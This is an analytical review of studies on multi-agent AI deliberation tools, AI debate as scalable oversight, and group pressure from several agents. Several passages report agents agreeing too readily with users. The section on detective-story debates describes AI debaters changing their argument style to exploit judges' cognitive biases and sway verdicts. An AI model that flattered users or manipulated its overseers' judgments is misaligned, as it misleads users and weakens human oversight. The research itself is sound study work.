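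Beside the conversation, the note-taking agent displays a summary, a list of points on which the participants agree, a list of open questions, and a map that links claims to their supporting reasons. The open questions are useful because a person leaving an ordinary chat may not notice which questions remain unsettled. The list of agreements is less clearly useful, because two of the three participants are programs and the list can also show the user to be in the minority.

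Neither deliberator has a persona or an assigned position. The prompts call for arguments and rebuttals, but they also instruct Command R to be "open to revision" and Llama to work "towards aligning priorities". The moderator's prompt states that the goal is progress, "not debate". These instructions keep the conversation pleasant, but they may encourage the agents to concede too soon.

Turkstra and colleagues evaluated the tool with 12 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each held several discussions on topics of their choice, then rated nine statements and answered seven open questions. All 12 agreed that the tool was easy to use and had helped them consider multiple perspectives, and 11 wanted to use such a system again. The study included no comparison session with a single chatbot, but Turkstra and colleagues still asked participants what the tool's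 major advantage over one was, which presupposes that it has an advantage. They did not ask for participants' opinions before and after the discussions, or test what participants had learned.

The complaints are more informative than the ratings. One participant thought the agents' replies were sometimes too closely aligned with the user's views. Turkstra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may tell users what they want to hear, or disagree superficially to appear oppositional. They had also instructed the agents to point out fallacies, but the agents tended to change the subject or stress a more relevant claim instead. A user who makes a fallacious argument may therefore never learn what is wrong with it.

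### Four parrots and a simulated lawyer

*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) tests the parrots on questions that have correct answers. Its prompt copies the description of four parrots from the original proposal, which Steging co-wrote. The Socratic parrot questions assumptions and definitions, the Cynical parrot attacks arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers other interpretations, and the Aristotelian parrot looks for weak logic.

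Steging and colleagues drew 250 yes-or-no questions from each of five collections, which covered law school exams, Japanese civil law, American tax law, privacy policies and general logic. No human took part. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini played a legal expert, who first answered the question. The same model then played all four parrots, choosing which ones should speak and in what order. The expert replied to their objections, restated or changed the answer, and decided whether to continue, for at most three rounds.

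Across all 1,250 questions, the parrots brought no significant improvement over asking the model once. Neither did a mock trial with a judge or a committee of three agents that revised their answers and voted. Average scores for the four methods differed by no more than 1.5 points out of 100.

Each group method disagreed with the single model on roughly 7.5 to 10 per cent of the questions. When the parrot method disagreed with the single model, it was right only 42.6 per cent of the time. Because the questions were yes-or-no, the single model was right in the other 57.4 per cent of those cases. Some of these disagreements were probably not caused by the parrots, because the expert's first answer came from a separate run and the model does not always answer the same way twice.

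In one example, a privacy policy allows an app to collect "any Information" about a device's geographical position, and the question was whether this covers location data from Wi-Fi. The single model incorrectly answered no because the policy does not mention Wi-Fi. The simulated expert answered yes and kept that answer after the parrots' input. Much of their discussion was about how strictly the test's writers would have applied their own labels, which would hardly help someone trying to understand a contract.

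These results don't show how people would react, since a simulated expert doesn't get bored or feel attacked, but they weaken the assumption that more criticism leads to better answers. The design would also need care with real users, because the prompt told parrots that agreed with the expert to stay silent. If three parrots agree and one objects, the user sees only the objection, and a user who is right could easily conclude that their position is weaker than it is.

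### Three replies to a first reaction

*What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier stage, when a person has a strong reaction to an issue but has not yet said anything in public. The prototype, StanceLab, began as coursework at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan. It has three agents, none of which has to defend its own position. The Interviewer asks one focused question about missing context, the Mentor offers one suggestion for organising the argument, and the Opponent raises one sharp but respectful challenge. All three reply to every message in parallel, and each can see what the others said earlier.

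Suppose Daniel wants his son's school to ban phones and plans to write to the other parents. He enters his opinion, "Ban them. My son can't get through a lesson without checking his." He names the parents' group as his audience and rates his confidence at 70 out of 100. The Interviewer asks whether he wants the ban during lessons or for the whole day. The Mentor suggests he open with what he wants the school to do. The Opponent points out that a pupil in the class may use her phone to monitor her blood sugar, and asks how the ban would affect her.

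Daniel can answer any of them or copy useful points into a draft. He ends by writing a short message in his own words, perhaps asking for phones to stay in lockers during lessons, except for medical use. He still supports a ban, but a narrower one, and he has dealt with an objection that another parent would probably have raised.

Hong and colleagues tested StanceLab with six members of a student developer community. Each student completed one task with the three roles and another with a single AI assistant, and the order of these two modes varied between students. In one task, they discussed whether their community should keep growing or shrink to restore personal ties. In the other, they discussed an issue of their own choice. Because each student discussed a different topic in each mode, the comparison can't separate the effect of the roles from that of the topic.

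All 12 sessions ended with a written message, so both modes succeeded equally on that measure. In the nine sessions where students gave a second rating, confidence rose by an average of 16.8 points, going up in seven and staying the same in two. That average combines both modes, so it can't show whether three agents work better than one. It is also unclear whether higher confidence is desirable. A student who has answered a serious objection has some reason to feel more confident, but so, in their own view, does a student who has only collected better arguments for what they already thought.

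In interviews, at least three students valued moments when a reply interrupted their way of thinking about the issue. One was asked whether the community's real problem was its size or something more specific, and insisted that this question had helped, rather than the greater number of words. The Opponent could be very useful, but it sometimes used weak analogies or attacked a point that the user had already abandoned. One student said that an irrelevant challenge would "only waste tokens".

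Three students found the parallel replies hard to manage. One usually replies to one person at a time, and even that takes 70 to 80 per cent of their attention. Another said that one session had turned into three. The user of a parallel panel has to compare the replies, decide which matter and combine them, whereas a single assistant can do some of this before it replies. In *Perspectra* (2025), a forum where AI experts help users develop research ideas, users can tag the agents they want in a discussion, which gives them more control over the pace. The first student suggested a different solution, in which the three roles would identify problems and one assistant would then help revise the text.

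A different student compared the three-role mode to posting on Facebook and "being publicly judged". The student knew that the replies came from a program, and the conversation was private, but three simultaneous responses to a personal topic still felt like a public reaction. This suggests that a system can feel like a social group even when its designer intended the agents only to help with reasoning. AI agents might therefore be able to exert normative influence, although one remark doesn't show that such pressure changes opinions.

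### Two dinner guests with opposed values

Nguyen tried to avoid superficial personas by giving two agents different moral principles. Alex is a technology executive who judges actions by their results, as utilitarians do, and values innovation and personal achievement. Bella is a human rights lawyer who believes that some duties and rights hold regardless of the results, a view called deontology. She values security, tradition and care for others. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges basic human values in a circle with conflicting ones on opposite sides.

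The conversation imitates a dinner party. The user picks a statement, such as "The government should legalise drugs", and the two agents, Alex and Bella, each reply to every message in at most 30 words. The program uses a separate model call to identify whom the user is addressing from the latest messages. That agent answers first, or the program chooses the order at random if the addressee is unclear. The user can also stay silent for a turn while Alex and Bella respond to each other.

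The program gives each agent its own version of the transcript. In Alex's version, only Alex's messages appear as the model's own, while Bella's and the human's appear as messages from named users. Bella's version swaps the two agents' roles. Without this arrangement, Bella's model would treat Alex's messages as its own. Each agent's prompt also describes the conversation as one with two users, so neither agent has any information that the other is an AI.

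Here Daniel would instead rate his agreement with a phone ban on a four-point scale, then start to argue. "I'm against it," Alex might say. "You'd be hiding a tool these children will use for the rest of their lives." Bella might answer, "So am I. Some of them need to reach a safe adult during the day, and nobody has asked them." Both defend their own positions without helping Daniel write anything, so he has to find his own reply.

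Agents with opposed values can still reach the same conclusion. Nguyen prompts each agent to choose a position at the start and keep it, but does not assign opposite positions. Alex and Bella could split over the phone ban, or they could both reject it for different reasons, as in this example. Daniel would then usefully hear two distinct arguments, but he would be outnumbered two to one. Nguyen found that the agents sometimes agreed too readily with each other as well as with the user. Chen, Tong and colleagues, in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examine a related loss of variety in groups of agents that generate ideas.

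Eight people tried the system, most of them with a background in computer science or AI. Each had one conversation with Alex and Bella and one with a single helpful assistant, on different topics and for up to seven minutes. The assistant used the same model, GPT-4.1-nano, and had the same word limit, which makes this a closer comparison than one between a chatbot and a search engine. The averages were:

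| Measure | Single assistant | Alex and Bella |
|---|---|---|
| Rating: agreed with me too easily (out of 4) | 2.63 | 2.38 |
| Rating: challenged my opinion (out of 4) | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Rating: quality of discussion (out of 4) | 1.88 | 2.75 |
| Rating: engagement (out of 4) | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Rating: felt more informed (out of 4) | 2.50 | 2.38 |
| Length of conversation (minutes) | 5.59 | 6.04 |
| Size of change in stated opinion (scale points) | 0.25 | 0.13 |

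Nguyen tested only the difference in discussion quality, because it was the largest, and found it statistically significant (p = .021). Picking the largest of seven differences makes a chance finding more likely, and the result would not pass a common correction for seven comparisons, which requires a p-value below about .007. The question was whether the conversation had clear arguments and "real back and forth", which also favoured the pair, because two agents that answer each other produce back and forth even if the user learns nothing from it.

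The average opinion changes correspond to two people moving by one point after talking to the assistant and one person doing so after talking to Alex and Bella. With so few people and such short conversations, this is weak evidence that two agents are less persuasive. The scale had only four points and no neutral option, so it would also miss small changes. Participants felt slightly less informed after hearing two agents, but that difference is also too small to mean much, and nobody tested their knowledge.

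Nguyen also used a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. People's messages changed more in meaning between the first and second halves of the conversation with Alex and Bella than with the assistant. This measure doesn't depend on what participants said they felt, but it doesn't show why their messages changed. A user might have developed a new line of thought, moved on to another subject, or begun complaining about the agents.

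In interviews, four of the eight participants said the two agents had made them reflect on their position or consider something new. One said, "I began to think more about the topic and the nuances of my opinion." Others complained that the agents repeated common arguments and returned to their talking points without responding to what the user had said. One person felt challenged but also attacked. Another, one of the few without an AI background, asked who Alex and Bella were and thought their replies came from earlier users. If people outside computer science often make that mistake, agents like these could exert more social pressure than designers expect.

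Three participants later tried a revised version that used a different model, GPT-4o mini, and told the agents to address the latest comment, avoid repetition and not agree merely to be polite. They found the agents more consistent and less quick to agree, though the agents sometimes asked too many questions. One participant still saw little development in the arguments and called the agents more "stubborn". Nguyen had told the original agents to keep their positions so that they would not drift toward the user's view, but agents that never concede a point soon run out of new arguments.

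### Reflection instead of belief change

After using StanceLab, Daniel still supports a phone ban, so a study of belief change might record no effect. But he has narrowed his proposal and answered an objection, and Hong and colleagues want designers to count changes like these. They propose judging a panel by whether at least one reply gives the user an "actionable diagnosis", such as missing context, a weak assumption, a relevant objection or a better way to frame the problem. Turkstra and colleagues also aim to bring out several perspectives without steering the user to a single outcome. Nguyen, whose agents changed almost nobody's stated opinion, concludes that such a system may be better at supporting reflection than at persuading people.

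There are good reasons to help users examine their opinions rather than try to change them. Whether to ban phones, for example, depends partly on how much weight a person gives to freedom, safety and learning, so a designer who measures success by changed minds has to decide which direction counts as progress. A person can also change their mind because an agent invented a fact or because two agents made them feel foolish, and a designer who measured only belief change would treat both as successes.

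People who report having reflected may not have done so. Participants can usually guess that the makers of a reflection tool hope to hear that it made them think. Confirmation bias can also lead someone to look for faults in every perspective but their own, then sincerely report having considered them all. Users may value an objection mainly because it helps them defend their position, which is reasonable before a public discussion but is different from examining whether the position is right.

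The proposal to look for at least one useful reply also automatically favours larger panels. If each reply independently has a chance *q* of being useful, the chance that at least one of *k* replies is useful is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *q* = 0.2, a single reply succeeds 20 per cent of the time and a set of three succeeds about 49 per cent of the time, even though the agents are no better. The measure also ignores the effort of reading the unhelpful replies, which some of the StanceLab students found tiring. A fairer test would compare three agents with one assistant that asks a question, makes a suggestion and raises an objection in a single reply of the same total length.

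Researchers could measure reflection more directly by asking people to state the best argument against their own view, before the conversation and again a week later. They could also compare the initial opinion and final message that StanceLab already records. Independent readers who don't know which mode the student used could check whether the student defines terms better in the final message or answers an objection ignored in the initial opinion. Hong and colleagues collected 12 final messages but did not have anyone score them this way.

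## Two AIs debating disputed facts about COVID-19 and climate change

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether hearing two sides brings people closer to the truth. Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested this with factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The participants, called judges, held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Each judged some claims after hearing one AI adviser argue for one answer, and most also judged claims after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides. Judgments about COVID-19 were right about 10 percentage points more often after the debates, although the way the researchers chose judges for the debates may explain part of that gain.

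The study is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways for people to check AI systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. They hoped that a person who could not find the flaw in an AI's argument would still recognise it when a second AI pointed it out. Argumentative designs for the public are based on the same hope.

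### Three rounds with two advisers or one

One false claim is that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently helps patients in hospital with COVID-19. The judge first marks the claim as true or false and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. Two GPT-4o agents then argue about it, one for "true" and the other for "false".

In the first round, each agent presents its case. The defender of the drug might cite an early study in which treated patients did better, and the opponent might cite large randomised trials that found no benefit. In the second round, the agents rebut each other's arguments. The opponent could point out that doctors in the early study chose whom to treat, so the treated patients may have been healthier to begin with. In the third round, both agents sum up. The judge then answers again, gives a new confidence rating and explains the decision in writing.

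In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer over three rounds, and the judge writes a comment of at least 50 characters in each. The researchers pick the adviser's side at random, so the adviser defends the right answer about half the time. Judges don't know which side is right or which answer the adviser would have chosen.

In both conditions, the agents could quote from a prepared collection of web pages, which included misinformation supporting the false answers. The judges could not open these pages and saw only the agents' arguments. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o to expand short search results into longer passages, so some of the quoted evidence may be the model's wording, although they tried to keep it faithful to the sources. They found reliable pages easily but often had to search for misinformation. An agent defending the truth therefore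 probably had better material, as it would on most well-researched subjects but not on a new rumour.

### What a rebuttal can add

Suppose that a judge accepts the single adviser's answer with probability *a* when it is right and with probability *b* when it is wrong. Because the adviser is right half the time,

accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

A judge who always follows the adviser has *a* = *b* = 1 and is right 50 per cent of the time, as is a judge who distrusts every adviser. To reach 70 per cent, a judge has to accept right answers much more often than wrong ones, for example 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones.

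A judge with a single adviser struggles to reach the right answer when the adviser is wrong, because nobody argues for that answer and the judge has to notice what is missing. More capable advisers can make the problem worse. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result. In a debate, somebody always defends the right answer, and the judge can compare how each side interprets the other's evidence.

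For the comparison to help, the agent defending the truth has to find the flaw in its opponent's case and explain it in terms the judge understands, and the judge has to tell a sound objection from one that merely sounds good. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), one AI agent proposed answers to coding and logic problems, a critic responded, and another AI model judged. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated criticism as a reason to check instead of taking the critic's word for it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference. A later version of the paper added mathematics and found no benefit for the weakest combinations of debater and judge.

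It also matters that one of the two sides is right. Elasky and Nakasako let AI debaters choose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems, so both could be wrong. Debate produced less accurate judgments than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, because the AI judges tended to endorse a plausible argument even when neither debater had the right answer. Judges who saw only the answers were at least as accurate as judges using either method. Rahman and colleagues avoid this problem by using claims that are either true or false, so one agent always defends the right answer. In public arguments, both sides can easily be wrong, for example about why prices rose.

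### Gains for mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans on Prolific and selected 68 as judges. Half had mainstream scientific views on COVID-19. The other half were sceptics, which in this study meant people who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The results for COVID-19 were:

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
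|---|---|---|
| Sessions with one adviser | 227 | 221 |
| Debate sessions | 232 | 216 |
| Gain in accuracy from debate (percentage points) | 15.2 | 4.7 |

Overall, the judges were right in 70.1 per cent of debates, which implies about 60 per cent with a single adviser. Mainstream judges gained more from debate than sceptics because they had done worse with one adviser, and both groups were about equally accurate after a debate. The published odds ratios, which compare the two groups' odds of being right, suggest that mainstream judges rose from roughly 56 to 71 per cent and sceptics from roughly 64 to 69 per cent. Mainstream judges may have been more willing to trust an adviser that sounded scientific, but the study did not test this.

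The difference between the groups may also be due to chance. A direct test of whether debate helped one group more than the other was not statistically significant (p = .13). The sceptics' gain of 4.7 points is itself compatible with no effect. If every session were an independent observation, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 9 points between two sets of about 220 sessions.

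The evidence on climate change is thinner. An earlier version of the study tested climate claims only with AI judges, and the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adds human judges. Its abstract reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 per cent across the two subjects, but breaks the gain down by belief only for COVID-19. The COVID-19 gains average about 10 points, so the lower figure is presumably for climate change.

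The most serious weakness is the order of the experiment. All 68 judges completed the sessions with a single adviser first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had better judges, who had also practised the task for about an hour. Suppose, for example, that the chosen judges had been right 63 per cent of the time with a single adviser and the rest only 51 per cent. The average for all 68 would be 60 per cent, and 3 points of debate's 10-point advantage would come from dropping the weaker judges, before counting any benefit from practice. Comparing the 51 only with their own earlier results would remove the effect of selection, but separating out the effect of practice would require randomising the order.

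The judges' beliefs may also have mattered less than the labels suggest. The researchers looked for claims where prior beliefs could affect the answer, and used GPT-4o to match claims to the survey's topics. Some claims still had little to do with a dispute over vaccines, for example, that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, or that flight has helped bats evolve defences against viruses. A judge who distrusts vaccines has no obvious reason to favour either answer on these claims, so correcting a wrong answer does not show that the judge overcame confirmation bias.

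### Confidence and harmful reversals

Accuracy measures only whether the final answer is right. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers they give with 80 per cent confidence are right. Calibration matters outside the laboratory because people who know they are unsure may check a claim before acting on it, while those who are confidently wrong probably won't. According to Rahman and colleagues, debate improved both calibration and accuracy.

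They also report that debate reduced harmful belief reversals, in which a judge begins with the right answer and ends with the wrong one. Final accuracy alone can't show how often this happens. Suppose 60 of 100 judgments are right at the start. An adviser that corrects 15 wrong judgments but talks judges out of 10 right ones raises the total to 65. So does an adviser that corrects five and misleads nobody. The second adviser is clearly preferable for anyone who worries about persuasive AI, so studies of this kind should report corrections and harmful reversals as well as final accuracy.

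Judges apparently saw more contrary evidence in debates, which may be why debates seem to protect people who start out right. Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the persuasion strategies in each conversation. The most common strategy, presenting evidence that conflicts with a claim, appeared in about 67 per cent of debates but only 43 to 48 per cent of conversations with an adviser defending the wrong answer. Appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare in both conditions. However, models did the labelling, and nobody tested whether the contrary evidence caused the better judgments.

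### AI judges with human profiles

In the second study, language models took the judges' place. Some received a persona matching one of the human judges, including age, gender, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. In one version, the debaters knew the persona and could adapt their arguments to it, and in another they did not. After debates on COVID-19, accuracy was as follows:

| Judge | Accuracy (per cent) |
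|---|---|
| People | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, without a persona | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5 |

Every kind of AI judge was more accurate after a debate than with a single adviser, and for Qwen the difference was 19 points. Rahman and colleagues suggest from these results that AI judges with human-like personas could help supervise advanced AI systems. That may be true, but the results are a poor guide to how people respond to debates. The judges with personas were right 8 points more often than the people they imitated, whereas an accurate imitation should make the same mistakes.

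The researchers also had the models judge the same conversations that people had judged. After debates, AI judges with personas gave the same answer as the person in 66.1 per cent of cases, compared with 67.9 per cent for those without. Two judges with accuracies of 78 and 70 per cent would agree in about 61 per cent of cases even if their errors were independent. If the accuracies in the table also held for these conversations, most of the agreement would arise because both judges were usually right. In consultancy, however, personas raised agreement with people from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent.

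GPT-4o's training data is another complication, because it probably included a good deal about COVID-19. The model could therefore sometimes identify a true claim whatever the debaters wrote, which a person who had never heard of the drug in question could not do.

### An adviser that is usually right

In the first of two experiments, Recchia and colleagues used an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whose own answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions. This was more realistic than an adviser that is wrong half the time, which gives researchers as many misleading conversations as helpful ones but which few people would keep consulting. They told participants that the assistant was correct most of the time but not always. Someone who copied all its answers would score 75 per cent.

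Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose these subjects so that few people would already know the answers. Half the participants first read a debate without rebuttals, made up of two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer. They then questioned a single assistant freely. The other half went straight to the conversation with the assistant.

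Talking to the assistant made people considerably more accurate than they had been alone, but their final accuracy was 71 per cent, below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying its answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy (p = .43).

When the assistant's own answer was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not (p < .001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it fits their finding that reading both arguments generally made people move less toward the assistant's answer, which helps when that answer is wrong and can hurt when it is right.

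Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose that seeing both sides makes people 20 points more accurate when the adviser is wrong and 5 points less accurate when it is right. If the adviser is wrong on a share *w* of questions, the overall change in accuracy is 20*w* − 5(1 − *w*) points:

| Share of questions on which the adviser is wrong | Overall change (percentage points) |
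|---|---|
| 50 per cent | +7.5 |
| 25 per cent | +1.25 |
| 10 per cent | −2.5 |

The 20 and the 5 are invented, but the pattern would hold for any similar trade-off. It may explain much of the difference between the two studies, since the single adviser was wrong half the time in one and a quarter of the time in the other. It also suggests that showing both sides of every factual question becomes less useful as models make fewer mistakes, unless the user can tell which questions the models are likely to get wrong.

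People who had read both arguments were also less accurate in their confidence. Recchia and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is higher when people are confident in wrong answers or doubtful about right ones. The average score was 0.376 for this group and 0.329 for the others. Perhaps the argument for the wrong answer left people hesitant on questions where the assistant was right. Rahman and colleagues found that calibration improved instead, but the single adviser in their study often gave people bad reasons to be confident.

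Participants still answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that the assistant had originally got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the assistant had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or did both. A single assistant can therefore provide some of the conflict found in a debate, if the user knows how to question it. All participants had received advice on how to do this, which ordinary users do not get.

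In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. People were more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. If research can strengthen a false belief, adding links to a debate's arguments may help less than designers of argumentative systems hope.

### When style sways the judge

Debate favours the truth only if judges respond to the substance of the arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In some debates, they changed one side's style of argument in ways meant to exploit common errors of judgment, while the evidence still came from the same story. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was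 guilty.

The changes in style moved verdicts toward the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers altered the truthful side in some debates and the false side in others, so the shift came from style and not from which side was true. However, they kept only altered debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so ordinary differences in style between two agents probably matter less.

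A shift of 8.6 points is nearly as large as the benefit that Rahman and colleagues attribute to debate on COVID-19 claims, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Liu and colleagues did not compare debates with single advisers, so their result gives no reason to prefer a single adviser, which can also use manipulative language and has no opponent to object. The result does show that having an opponent is not enough to cancel the effect of such language. An operator who wanted one side to win could give both agents equal speaking time and the same evidence and still favour one of them, and a user would find this harder to notice than a missing argument.

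### From facts to values

Suppose a school board is deciding whether to make pupils wear masks during a COVID-19 outbreak, and one parent thinks homemade cloth masks filter the air as well as surgical ones. In a debate, an agent can correct this by citing measurements, and researchers can count the correction as a gain in accuracy. But a parent who knows exactly how well each mask works still has to weigh the children's discomfort against their teachers' protection. Facts alone cannot settle that, so researchers cannot score the parent's final decision as right or wrong.

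When a claim is false, its defender has to misread a source, leave something out or contradict known facts, which the opponent can expose. In a dispute about values, both agents may rely entirely on true statements and weigh them differently, so there may be no mistake to find and the more skilful speaker may win on skill alone. Even strong evidence that debate helps people judge factual claims therefore would not show that it improves their moral or political judgments. The persona debate that Shi and colleagues studied mostly concerned moral and political questions, and it changed opinions no more than a list of arguments did.

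Agreement between people also means something different on value questions. After the COVID-19 debates, mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate, which is welcome because the questions had correct answers. If parents with opposite priorities all came to support the mask rule after a debate, they might have been persuaded by good reasons, but they might also have been swayed by pressure or a one-sided presentation. This is one reason to test factual and value questions separately, as Lee and Lee do in their experiment on group pressure.

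Most public disputes mix the two kinds of question, so some of the benefit may carry over. Researchers could measure this by testing what the parents know about masks before and after the debate and recording their opinion of the rule separately.

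## One, three or five AI agents that share an opinion

When all the agents share an opinion, adding more of them can increase their influence only through extra arguments or through the size of the group itself. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of size by giving one, three or five agents the same arguments. They report that people who disagreed with three agents moved toward the agents' opinion, while people who disagreed with one did not. People felt the most pressure from five agents, but five were not clearly more persuasive than one.

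### One script for every group

The researchers, at the National University of Singapore, recruited 104 people online and randomly assigned each to one, three or five agents. Two people did not finish and eight failed an attention check. That left 94 people, with 31 assigned to one agent, 33 to three and 30 to five. The counts of men and women add up to only 93 because one person in the three-agent group is listed as neither, but the statistical tests use 94.

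Each participant discussed whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads and whether violent video games contribute to youth violence. The agents took the participant's side on one question and the opposite side on the other. They had names and cartoon faces, and participants knew that all the agents were programs.

A host agent introduced each topic and asked everyone for an opinion. The other agents then delivered lines that the researchers had written in advance. Those opposing self-driving cars argued that sensors can fail, that the cars collect data about their passengers, and that it is hard to say who is responsible for a crash. In the larger groups, the agents took turns presenting these arguments, while in the one-agent version the same agent presented them all in the same order. GPT-4 wrote only the short replies that acknowledged what the participant had said and asked for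 more.

This comparison is stricter than those in most studies of AI groups, but the versions still differed in more than the number of speakers. Agents in the larger groups praised each other's points, with lines such as "I couldn't agree with Cody more". According to one participant, the host ended by announcing something like "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree". A lone agent has no colleague to praise it, so the experiment compared one speaker with a group that emphasized its agreement. That emphasis may have mattered more than the number of speakers. A further version, in which three agents made the same arguments without mentioning each other, would show how much it mattered.

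The format may also have contributed. One agent that makes every argument can sound like a lecturer, whereas a new speaker may renew the listener's attention. In that case, several agents could persuade people better than one without creating any social pressure.

### Measuring shift and polarisation

Participants answered five questions about each topic before the conversations and again after them. One asked how likely they would be to vote for self-driving cars in a referendum. The answers ran from 1 to 6 with no neutral option, so the midpoint is 3.5. If *O* is a person's opinion score, the opinion shift is

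shift = *O*<sub>after</sub> − *O*<sub>before</sub>, if the agents supported the proposal

shift = *O*<sub>before</sub> − *O*<sub>after</sub>, if the agents opposed it

A positive number always means movement toward the agents. Individual polarisation ignores the agents and compares the person's distance from the midpoint before and after:

change in polarisation = |*O*<sub>after</sub> − 3.5| − |*O*<sub>before</sub> − 3.5|

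Suppose a woman who mildly supports self-driving cars, at 4.5, talks to agents that oppose them and ends at 2.5. She has shifted by 2 points and changed sides. Her change in polarisation is |2.5 − 3.5| − |4.5 − 3.5| = 1 − 1 = 0, because she is as far from the midpoint, 3.5, as before. Measuring only polarisation would therefore not show that her opinion had changed.

Small increases in individual polarisation can also widen the gap between people. Song and colleagues found that participants became 0.58 points more extreme on average when five agents agreed with them. If two people start at 2 and 5 and each shifts by that amount, they end at 1.42 and 5.58, and the gap between them grows from 3 points to 4.16.

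### Three agents persuaded opponents and one did not

When the agents argued against their opinion, people with three agents moved an average of 0.51 points toward the agents' position, and people with one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. The published standard deviations imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.1 for the difference of 0.67. Three agents were therefore probably more persuasive than one here, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. No other pair of groups differed significantly in opinion shift.

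The single agent was an unusually weak persuader. A shift of 0.51 is about 10 per cent of the length of the scale, and in the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues a single chatbot produced a shift of about 9 per cent. That chatbot could choose facts to suit the person it was talking to, while the agents in Singapore mostly followed a script. The participants in Singapore had also written out their opinions and reasons beforehand, and in Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment people who wrote down their answers first were harder to influence. Extra agents may add less when the first one is already persuasive.

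The advantage also depended on the topic. On video games, people with three agents moved 0.33 points toward the agents' opinion, while people with one agent moved 0.22 points away from it. On self-driving cars, the number of agents made practically no difference (p = .92). Song and colleagues had chosen both topics because they considered them fairly neutral, so the difference does not simply reflect people having settled opinions on one topic and open ones on the other.

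With 16 main tests, some differences could easily be due to chance. Song and colleagues compared the three groups on four measures (opinion shift, polarisation, normative influence and informational influence), separately for cars, video games, agreement and disagreement. These divisions overlap, since every conversation about cars also belongs under agreement or disagreement. Seven of the 16 tests had p-values below .05, while chance alone would produce about one on average. However, the usual correction for 16 comparisons requires a p-value of about .003, and the smallest of the seven, calculated from the published test statistics, is about .006. That correction is too strict for overlapping tests, but the results on opinion shift still need to be replicated before anyone designs a system around them.

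The groups may also have differed from the start. Participants with one agent agreed more strongly with statements such as "I don't give in to others easily" (5.87 out of 7, against 5.37 with three agents and 5.25 with five). They were also less favourable to AI (4.18, against 4.71 and 4.72). Neither difference was statistically significant, so Song and colleagues left these scores out of the later analysis. But with groups of 30, a noticeable difference can fail to reach significance, and both differences would make the one-agent group harder to persuade. Including the scores would have shown how much of the advantage remained.

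### Agreement and more extreme opinions

When the agents took the participant's own side, polarisation rose by 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. The difference between five and three was significant, but the difference between five and one was not (p = .096). The increase was smallest with three agents, whereas it should have fallen between the other two if each added agent made people more extreme. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), an article from the researchers' own university, reports that more agents led to stronger polarisation and warns of echo chambers, but these results do not support a claim that broad.

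The results for opinion shift and polarisation are also hard to reconcile, given how the two are calculated. When agents agree with a person, the two measures are identical as long as the person stays on the same side of the midpoint. For example, a man who starts at 5 and ends at 5.6 after talking to agents that also support self-driving cars has shifted 0.6 points toward the agents and become 0.6 points more polarised. The two measures should therefore give nearly the same result in the agreement conversations, yet the groups did not differ in opinion shift (p = .54) and differed clearly in polarisation (p ≈ .007). The different statistical tests used in the two analyses cannot explain so large a discrepancy.

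Some participants may have crossed the midpoint. Someone who moves from 4 to 2 after hearing agents agree with them has shifted 2 points away from the agents, but the formula records a 1-point rise in polarisation, since 2 is farther from 3.5 than 4 is. A few such people in the five-agent group would raise its polarisation score even though they had abandoned the opinion that the agents shared. Alternatively, the agents' stance may not always have matched the participant's average score, or one of the analyses may contain an error. These explanations cannot be told apart from the published averages. Until someone checks the individual answers, the figure of 0.58 is weak evidence that hearing several agents agree with them entrenches people in their views.

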